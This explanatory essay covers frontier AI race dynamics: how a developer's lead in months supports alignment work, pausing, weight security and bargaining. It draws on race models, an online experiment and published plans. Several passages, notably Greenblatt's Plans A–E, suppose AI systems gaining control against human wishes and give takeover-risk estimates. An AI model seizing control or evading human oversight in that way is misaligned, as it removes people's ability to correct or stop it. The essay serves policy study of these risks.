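# How AI safety safeguards depend on the size of the lead over rivals

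## What a lead is, and why four safeguards depend on it

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Many people inside these companies believe that later models could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because AI systems gain control against human wishes. The safety measures they propose mostly take time. A developer has to delay its work if it wants to understand one model before building the next, stops after an accident, or moves to tighter security. The closer its nearest competitor, the more likely it is to be overtaken while it waits. A good deal of safety planning therefore depends on the size of the lead, which is the margin by which one developer or country is ahead of a named rival, measured in months unless another unit is given. The actor ahead is the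 leader, and the rival closest behind it is the follower.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this passage in arguing for cooperation between companies. By September 2026, Axios was describing a choice between slowing down and falling behind, or pressing ahead and losing control, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Four safeguards recur in plans for escaping that choice: time for alignment work, willingness to pause, security, and leverage in negotiations.

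### Months and capability

A lead in months differs from a capability gap, which is the difference in what two actors' best systems can do at one moment. Suppose that the leader is three months ahead, and measure capability by the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can finish. If that length doubles every six months, three months of progress multiply it by about 1.4, so the leader's model can finish 14-hour tasks when the follower's can finish ten-hour tasks. If progress speeds up until the length doubles every three months, the same lead means that the leader's model can finish 20-hour tasks when the follower's can finish ten-hour tasks. The follower also catches up to any fixed level sooner at the faster pace, going from ten-hour to 14-hour tasks in six weeks instead of three months.

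The difference matters because some safeguards need a certain amount of time, such as the weeks it takes to study a model, while others depend on what a rival's system can do today. The difference may also be growing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. If he is right, a one-month lead in late 2026 is a larger gap in capability than it was a year earlier.

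The length of a lead also depends on how much the follower can copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American work. They do this partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and partly by reusing techniques that others have already shown to work.

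A company's lead over other companies differs from a country's lead over other countries. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, put American systems "at least several months" ahead and called for a national lead of 12 to 24 months. Neither figure measures how far any American company is ahead of the next. If one American company is a month ahead of its domestic competitor, and the best Chinese developer is six months behind them both, the leader can slow down alone for a month before someone passes it. If a law slowed both American companies, they would have about six months. National leads can also be measured in units other than time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power.

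### Burning the lead

Burning a lead means deliberately slowing down and letting rivals catch up in order to spend the time on safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, contrasts this with dropping out of the race, where a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. The main attraction of burning a lead is that it needs nobody else's consent. Its limit is that "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you", which may be little if every developer is racing, even in the hope of winning a lead to burn. One of the published plans that state a lead in months, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes between one and twelve.

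Whether such a sum is enough depends on how long the safety work takes, which is disputed. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Both are judgements about unfinished research. Lifland still thinks a lead is worth having, because if negotiation failed he would go as slowly as possible without losing, but he doesn't think a lead could make development safe by itself.

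However, slowing down for a month may shorten the lead by less than a month. If Chinese developers owe much of their speed to American models, an American delay slows them too. ChinaTalk's analysis distinguishes two policies. Holding finished models back for longer before release would probably preserve the true gap, because the followers would have less to learn from. Restricting the leaders' computing power or their use of AI in research would remove a sizable part of the lead, though probably not all of it.

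### How a lead supports each safeguard

Alignment work is research into making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and it takes time at each stage. Carlsmith argues that a developer must learn enough from one generation of models to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most of the research. A lead gives the developer months to do this work before it has to build the next model.

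A company can more easily order a pause when no rival is about to overtake it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted that in a race with no finish line, the front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed the further it is ahead of the second-place company. Formal race models, such as one described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, give a similar result when the rewards for being first are enormous.

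Security mainly means protecting the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Strong protection slows staff down by making it less convenient to use the weights and outside software. A lead gives a developer time to absorb this delay, and security protects the lead by making it harder for rivals to steal the weights.

Bargaining leverage is the ability to get a rival to accept limits. The leader can offer access or restraint that the follower values, or threaten to pull further ahead. Anthropic claims in its paper that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large capability advantage. The company is an interested party, since the export controls it asks for would also hold back its competitors, and the paper offers little evidence for this particular claim.

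In all four cases, the lead gives the leader an opportunity that it may choose not to take. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that US President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that the country must not lose its lead over China. A government that values the lead for its own sake will protect it rather than use it for safety, however long it grows.

Some forms of restraint don't require a lead. Carlsmith gives a simple model of two countries in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country rushes, you have reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable as long as each side expects the other to cooperate.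 Carlsmith adds that real governments may not believe in the risk, in which case the model fails.

Even in a stag hunt, a lead limits how much the leader loses if it cooperates and its rival does not. Askell and her co-authors list this kind of limited exposure among the conditions that favour cooperation. A leader that is eight months ahead and slows for two will still be ahead if its rival keeps going. The follower has no such protection, so the lead makes the first step easier only for the leader.

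### One budget for several purposes

The four safeguards can depend on a lead in two ways. One is that they draw on the same months, so time spent on one may be unavailable for another. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which advises an imaginary developer called Magma, describes a similar competition for effort. It warns that Magma's goals trade off against each other, and divides most of the preparation between raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and what it calls extreme security.

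Suppose a developer has an eight-month lead. It plans four months of slowdown for alignment work, expects strict security to cause two months of delay, and keeps two months in reserve. Then an unexpected advance by a rival cuts the lead to three months. Even with no reserve, alignment work and security need six. If the developer keeps its security measures in full, it has one month left for alignment work. If it drops them, it has three, but the weights become easier to steal at a time when a theft would eliminate the rest of the lead.

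This arithmetic assumes that each month serves only one purpose, which is too strict. While capability researchers wait for a secure data centre, alignment researchers can study the existing model. If the two months of security delay all fell within the four months of alignment work, the original plan would have needed only four months, with four in reserve. After the loss, the developer would be one month short instead of three. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies called for an option to slow down, and they seem to have had a similar overlap in mind. Their letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, lists work on emerging risks, security measures and stronger oversight as uses for the same extra time. The actual overlap is uncertain, because security rules that slow capability research also slow the alignment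 researchers who need the same weights.

With a shared budget, losing part of the lead hurts by degrees, and the developer keeps some choice about where the damage falls.

### One cause for several failures

The other way is through a shared cause, when losing the lead removes the reason or the will to use any safeguard, including those the developer still has time for. Suppose the eight-month lead shrinks to one month. The developer could still spend that month on safety, but if a competitor will release an equivalent model in five weeks, a short pause no longer keeps the dangerous capability out of the world, expensive security protects something others are about to have anyway, and offering to slow down gives the developer little to bargain with. Managers who see this may spend the last month on speed. The July letter, which 1,224 employees signed, describes the "intense competitive pressure"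 on each company and country.

Alignment work is a partial exception. It makes the developer's own model safer whatever rivals do, and Carlsmith points out that even a developer that has dropped out of the race can publish safety research for others to use. Doing alignment research therefore probably depends less on having a lead than waiting for its results does.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several safeguards fail from one shared cause. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent then understates the chance that they all fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and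 nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

The four safeguards presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let each fail 20% of the time. If they are independent, all four fail together in

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16% of cases. Now suppose instead that the lead collapses with probability 20%. After a collapse each safeguard fails with probability 80%; otherwise each fails with probability 5%. Any single safeguard is exactly as reliable as before:

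0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

But the chance that all four fail together is

0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.082,

or about 8.2%, roughly fifty times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the cases in which the lead collapses. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. What carries over is that someone who examined the safeguards one at a time would find the same 20% in both cases and could miss the difference entirely.

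The result also assumes that any one working safeguard is enough. If a plan needs all four, the shared cause makes it less likely to fail. At least one safeguard fails in 35% of cases with the shared cause, compared with 59% when the safeguards are independent, because failures with a shared cause tend to happen together. The actual safeguards fall between these two cases, since a pause can make up for late alignment work, but good alignment research does nothing to prevent theft.

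Dung and Mai's comparison of seven alignment techniques suggests that losing a lead could also do damage within alignment research. They count unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the performance or money given up to make a system safe, as one condition in which a technique can fail. The two techniques with the highest tax have the fewest other weaknesses, but private companies are unlikely to adopt them for fear of falling behind. The low-tax techniques, which are in common use today, share almost all of their weaknesses. A company that loses its lead would then fall back on the methods most likely to fail together. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiment.

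Each safeguard probably has its own minimum lead, so describing the lead as either intact or collapsed is a simplification. Suppose that bargaining leverage requires a lead of 12 months, a pause six, alignment work four and strict security two. If the lead shrank gradually from 14 months to one, the leader would lose its leverage first and its security last, with time to change plans in between. If a rival stole the weights and cut the same lead to one month overnight, the leader would lose all four at once.

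## Race models and an experiment on safety as the margin shrinks

Economists and philosophers have written mathematical models of competition to develop a dangerous technology. The models help show what one has to assume for a shorter lead to imply less safety, but they can't forecast what a particular company will do, and most of their numbers are invented. In an early model, the implication holds almost exactly. The relationship is less simple in later models, and in one of them developers slow down when nobody can ever get ahead.

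### Deriving safety from the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because only the first AI matters.

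Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's capability gap over the follower. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning in this way is worth just under s − D to the follower, since that is the probability that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the probability that the leader's AI works times the value the follower places on that outcome. The follower therefore overtakes if

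s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still finishing first, so it stops at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Let e = 0.5. With a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster is 20%. With a gap of 0.2, it chooses 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. If the leader kept its safety at 0.8 after the gap shrank to 0.2, the follower would overtake it. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which is worth almost 0.6 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.4. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the follower gains nothing by overtaking, which happens at 0.4, where both options are worth 0.2 to the follower.

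Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader is completely safe, and a longer lead adds nothing. Reducing enmity can raise safety as much as extending the lead. If enmity (e) fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a gap of 0.2 would again be enough for a safety level of 0.8.

The gap is measured in units of safety, which can be converted into months. If complete safety would delay a project by ten months, then D = 0.4 is a four-month lead. With e = 0.5, the leader spends eight months on precautions, twice its lead, and still wins, because the follower also fears a disaster and spends four months on precautions. With e = 1, the follower takes no precautions, and the leader can spend exactly four months. Carlsmith's limit, that a developer can spend no more time on precautions than the length of its lead, therefore describes the most hostile case, and a leader can exceed it when the follower shares some of its fear.

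### More teams, and what they know about each other

When more than two teams compete and all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters more to winning than skimping on safety does. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous by shrinking the typical lead.

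These results depend on the teams seeing the gap between them. In another version of the model each team knows only its own capability, and in a third no team knows even that. The authors thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this last case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Safety doesn't depend on the actual lead in either version, because teams that know only their own capability base their precautions on that, and teams that don't know it all choose the same level of precaution.

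The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 0.4 | Five teams, µ = 0.4 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 82% | 89% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 87% | 9.7% | 22% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When skill matters a great deal, for example, a team that knows nothing has little to gain from taking a risk, whereas a team that discovers a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut its precautions. Public knowledge of everyone's capability is somewhat safer than private knowledge when skill matters little, but private knowledge is safer when skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom wins.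 In that case, adding teams lowers the risk, from 3.0% to 1.3% in the table, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

Even so, secrecy is a doubtful policy. The authors warn that it can interfere with building trust, which lowers enmity and so reduces the risk in every version of the model. The teams in the model also choose only once and never see what the others did, so the model leaves out the main practical use of information about a rival, which is to respond to it.

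### When a leader gains by slowing down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, which is slower than that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk generally grows with the excess. Each firm cares only about its profit, which rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's grows.

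A firm that slows from full speed to the pace of safety research gives up some growth. If it slows alone, it loses (1 − g)α. If both firms slow together, each still loses (1 − g)α from its own slower progress but recovers (1 − g)β because its rival also progresses more slowly, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with what they call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the changing risk the firms face.

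If the effective hazard is below the cost of slowing together, the firms race. If it is above the cost of slowing alone, racing forever is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. If it is between the two costs, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by being the only one to switch. Which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

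One of the paper's examples falls in this middle range. It sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so slowing together costs 0.5, slowing alone costs 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader's capability is exactly at the level that safety research can handle and 0.1 above the follower's. If the leader races, its expected profit is 0.3448 for each unit of profit it earns at the start. If it slows until the follower catches up and both then race, it gets 0.3396, so it would have earned more by racing. But if the follower also slows after catching up, the paper's formulas give the leader about 0.370. The lead and the risk are the same in all three cases. Carlsmith's stag hunt has the same structure.

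When restraint succeeds in this model, the leader gives up its whole lead. It holds back until the follower draws level, and from then on both advance at the pace of safety research. A longer lead can make this less attractive. If the gap in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the same formulas would value slowing down at about 0.339, less than the 0.345 from racing. The leader would be giving up a more profitable position and waiting longer for shared restraint to begin. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this gives the follower a reason to race to narrow the gap, since a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to accommodate it.

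*Racing to the Precipice* implies the opposite, that a wider gap never makes the leader less safe. The results differ because in the older model the leader takes precautions and still finishes first, while in the newer one it has to let the follower catch up, and being ahead is itself profitable. Which model is closer to the truth for a real company probably depends on whether it intends to give up a small part of its lead or all of it.

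If safety research is far behind when the game begins, the leader races forever, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while existing systems continued to create risk. Faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms all make mutual restraint easier to sustain, but none of them guarantees it in the middle range, where a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

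Information about rivals is dangerous in the older model, where a firm can respond to it only by cutting corners, but it can help in the newer one, where the prospect of discovery deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capability stays hidden until it deploys the model, after a fixed delay. In the middle range, mutual restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay makes cheating more attractive by letting a firm build a large lead before its rival notices. Above that range restraint can survive any delay, and below it restraint fails however short the delay is. Companies can respond to each other, so the newer model probably fits them better on this point, at least where the concern is a secret training effort that goes on for months. Fudenberg and Koh cite related work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) on how incomplete information about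 unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

### Racing for a lead that nobody has yet

A developer may race because it fears losing a lead or because it hopes to gain one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the second motive. In its model, three labs start level at the beginning of a takeoff period, when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. They race to build a system that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower lab knows more about how to handle each level of capability when it reaches it.

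These labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Second, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. In Gan's calibration, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance when all three are tied.

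Gan measures the pressure by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the total risk built up over the takeoff period, before a lab will accept it. If the labs decide together, delay has to compensate only for the lower value of later profits, which he sets at r = 0.25% a month. For one of N competing labs the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hazard externality raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%, and the contest adds another 7.5%. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of delay that would reduce the hazard by less than about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together.

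Three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research shares, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%. Gan calls the comparison illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs in the model would match those figures. Only the results under the common rule are outputs of the model. If he instead assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

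How much of the danger comes from the contest is also uncertain. Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality one at a time. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it second eliminates only 39%, because the two forces multiply each other. The average is 65%, or 44% in the case that starts from a 25% probability.

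Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to the level that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their own only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The restrained lab also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize. A voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord of September 2026 lets each company decide how fast to go.

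Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a similar weakness. When Gan makes every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from serving customers. Racing risk falls to about 54%, compared with 4% under the same safety requirement and a common rule on research. This result depends heavily on the assumption that labs get nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, which makes the modeled labs too ready to move computing power into research.

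More labs make the race faster in this model. With two labs, it takes 27.7 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%, while with four it takes 14.6 months and the probability is 81%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though their expected payoff from achieving it is negative. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make the technology more or less dangerous on arrival, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

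Adding a competitor works differently in the two models. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and find that the firms shift some of those resources from safety to speed. Their result is therefore closer to an argument against splitting up existing companies than to one about newcomers with their own money.

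### A tie that nobody can break

One of Gan's results conflicts with the claim that a shorter lead means less safety. If every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from one shared frontier, and the lead is zero for as long as the arrangement lasts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams with a known gap of zero take no precautions and disaster is certain, but in Gan's model the labs slow down to the pace of the common rule.

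Publication removes both reasons for haste. A lab that speeds up brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so its odds of winning the prize stay at one third. Its research also adds to the risk on a frontier that all the labs share. A lab that does a third of the research adds a third of the hazard and saves a third of the time, so it weighs hazard against time just as the whole industry would. The threshold for accepting a month of delay falls back to 0.25%.

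The two models are compatible because having no lead is different from being unable to gain one. Level teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cut their precautions because the slightest cut would put one of them in front, whereas level labs that share everything cannot gain a lead this way. A small margin is dangerous in these models because a developer can move ahead of a rival by taking a risk. A policy that removes this possibility may do more for safety than one that lengthens a developer's lead.

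But complete and immediate publication is hard to achieve. A lab that delays publishing its findings keeps a head start for that long, which gives labs some reason to race again. Keeping some research private also gives a lab a reason to hurry. Gan does not mention that the findings would also reach foreign rivals. American labs that shared everything among themselves could stop racing each other and still race against Chinese developers, unless those developers joined too.

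Because the labs start level and Gan leaves observable leads out of the model, his results can't show how a leader behaves as an existing lead shrinks. They do show that while a lab with a lead can use it for safety work, the prospect of winning one is a large part of what makes all the labs hurry.

### An experiment with paired players

The models assume that players calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do. Participants recruited online were matched in pairs and played companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth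 £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earned a few points each round, with more for choosing Unsafe. Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step with a setback risk of only 10%, which gives an expected 99 points and leaves the other with fewer than nine. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie and expect about seven points each. Each player has a strong reason to take one more risk than the other, but both do badly if they keep trying to.

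Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and the data did not support them. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. They added the 10% group after the early results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that group chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions from the second round onwards, compared with about 56% in the other two groups.

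The findings about competition come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers devised after seeing these results. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players were considerably more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. This held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last move. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, although this association was only marginally significant in the fullest version.

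The evidence on position is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), or about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This would lower a 56% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 49%. The estimate adjusts for the player's first-round choice. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

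The effect reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The interaction term for these players is 0.466 (p = 0.011), which brings the coefficient to +0.170 if the opponent had just chosen Safe. In that case, players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to take another risk. In the versions that estimate a single effect of position for everyone, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant at the 5% level. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore stronger than its regressions support.

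Part of the difficulty is that players can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponent. A player who is one step ahead has made two more Unsafe choices. If some people like the Unsafe option, they will tend both to be ahead and to choose it again, which can hide any tendency of a lead to make players more cautious. A real developer may instead be ahead because it has more computing power or better researchers, and the experiment does not include that kind of lead.

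Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Two of its four strategies copy the opponent's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When the simulated players respond strongly to differences in earnings, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. Starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying at 90%. To match the participants' behaviour, however, the researchers had to assume that players responded only weakly to earnings and often chose at random. The simulation therefore supports the idea that people copy their rivals, but it is less good at explaining how often they take risks.

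Such a game can show that people playing for a few pounds respond to a rival's risky choices even when they bear the risk of responding themselves. It is weaker evidence about companies, where boards, investors and regulators influence decisions over months, and where a catastrophe would harm many people besides the winner. Shared risk could also lead to different behaviour from private risk, because a company that loses the race to a reckless competitor may suffer the same catastrophe as the winner, while a player who loses this game to a reckless opponent keeps a few points. The experiment also can't establish that losing a lead makes anyone less careful, because the researchers did not control who was ahead. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of a lead from the effect of the habits that produced it.

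## Published plans and the months of lead they require

A modeller can give the labs in a race model any amount of time, but people who write plans for real developers have to say where the time will come from and how much they expect. Three plans published since 2024 do this, with figures ranging from one month to ten years.

### A two-year lead with several uses

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States has to reach superintelligence before China does. By superintelligence he means billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the best human ones. He expects them to emerge from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up. Developers might then have only months to learn how to control systems vastly smarter than people, and he thinks they may have to slow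 down partway through, for example by six months, to be more confident of safety. He also suggests moving a large fraction of computing power from capability research to alignment.

A country can do this only if its lead is long enough to allow the delay. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", because the United States would race through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With about two years, it could "cash in" part of its lead. Carlsmith calls this burning the lead. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how much margin an intermediate lead would give, and the claim that two years would be enough rests on his judgement. His example of a six-month delay does imply a minimum, since a country less than six months ahead would probably lose its lead before the delay ended.

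He calls a two-year lead healthy but does not predict that the United States will have one. In 2024 he rated the best Chinese models equal to those of second-tier American labs. He thought that better algorithms might soon be worth as much to American labs as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he expected China to steal those algorithms unless the labs drastically tightened their security, and he feared that the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that has now passed. ChinaTalk's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lead is much closer to his bad case than to his good one, and the six-month delay would use up nearly all of it.

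Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He would also use the lead to enforce safety norms and to keep new weapons away from rogue states. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting those rules.

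Most of these purposes don't shorten the lead. A country that is far ahead can deter an attack and bargain at the same time without losing any of its lead. Slowing down for alignment does shorten the lead, and so weakens everything else that depends on it. A six-month delay would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months, which is still in the range that Aschenbrenner considers decisive, but it would cut an eight-month lead to two months, the length at which he expects an all-out race. His plan therefore can't simply be scaled down for a shorter lead.

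Aschenbrenner also allows that a lead of only months might be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion. If so, the leader has more reason to keep its lead than to use it for safety work, and the follower has more reason to do something desperate. He expects a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival pulls away.

### Political will and takeover risk

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, asks instead how much political will there is to deal with the problem, and treats the time available as depending largely on the answer. For each level of political will, he estimates a takeover risk, the probability that AI systems gain control against human wishes. Several of the plans end in a handoff, in which people let AI systems take charge of developing their own successors and keeping them safe.

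| Plan | Political will | Time available | How the time is spent | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI advances slowly and under control | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort | Between A and E |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly rough handoff | Between A and E |
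| D | A small team inside the company, with little support from it | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AI systems with limited computing power, and preparing a handoff that might be safe | Between A and E |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None | Trying to raise political will | 75% |

These percentages are one researcher's judgements about unprecedented events. They are useful mainly for showing how large he thinks the gap is between the best case and the worst.

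Takeover risk is 68 percentage points lower in Plan A than in Plan E. That averages a little more than half a point per month over 120 months, but the average is a poor estimate of how much each month reduces risk. The first months of a pause may well reduce it more than the last. More importantly, the plans differ in much besides time. Governments that cooperate for ten years can also make every developer take precautions, and they remove much of the fear of being overtaken.

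Plans D and E show the effect of political will more clearly because neither includes much time. Any reduction in risk between them has to come from a few people using the resources they have. Even a company nine months ahead would be in Plan D or E if its managers didn't care about takeover risk. Separating the effect of time from the effect of will would require estimates for the same company with leads of different lengths, such as Plan C with two months and with nine.

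Gan's model produces a similar fall when racing labs adopt a common rule. This only weakly supports Greenblatt's figures, because Gan took his starting point from a scenario and his common rule changes both the time available and how the labs behave.

Greenblatt concludes that people working on the problem should mostly try to advance Plans C and D, which cover the cases where the lead is a few months or less, because a plan can greatly reduce risk and still be a poor use of effort if the conditions for it rarely occur. This focus makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

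### AI 2040 and its plan for a short lead

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario presented as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries use the extra decade. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. They confine these systems to secure data centres and have them work on alignment and other problems until people trust them enough to give them more authority, perhaps around 2040.

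Plan A gets its ten years without a lead. The plan has four principles, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project. One is to let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no project gets far ahead. Another is to publish the research done in frontier training centres. A similar arrangement removes the reasons for haste in Gan's model.

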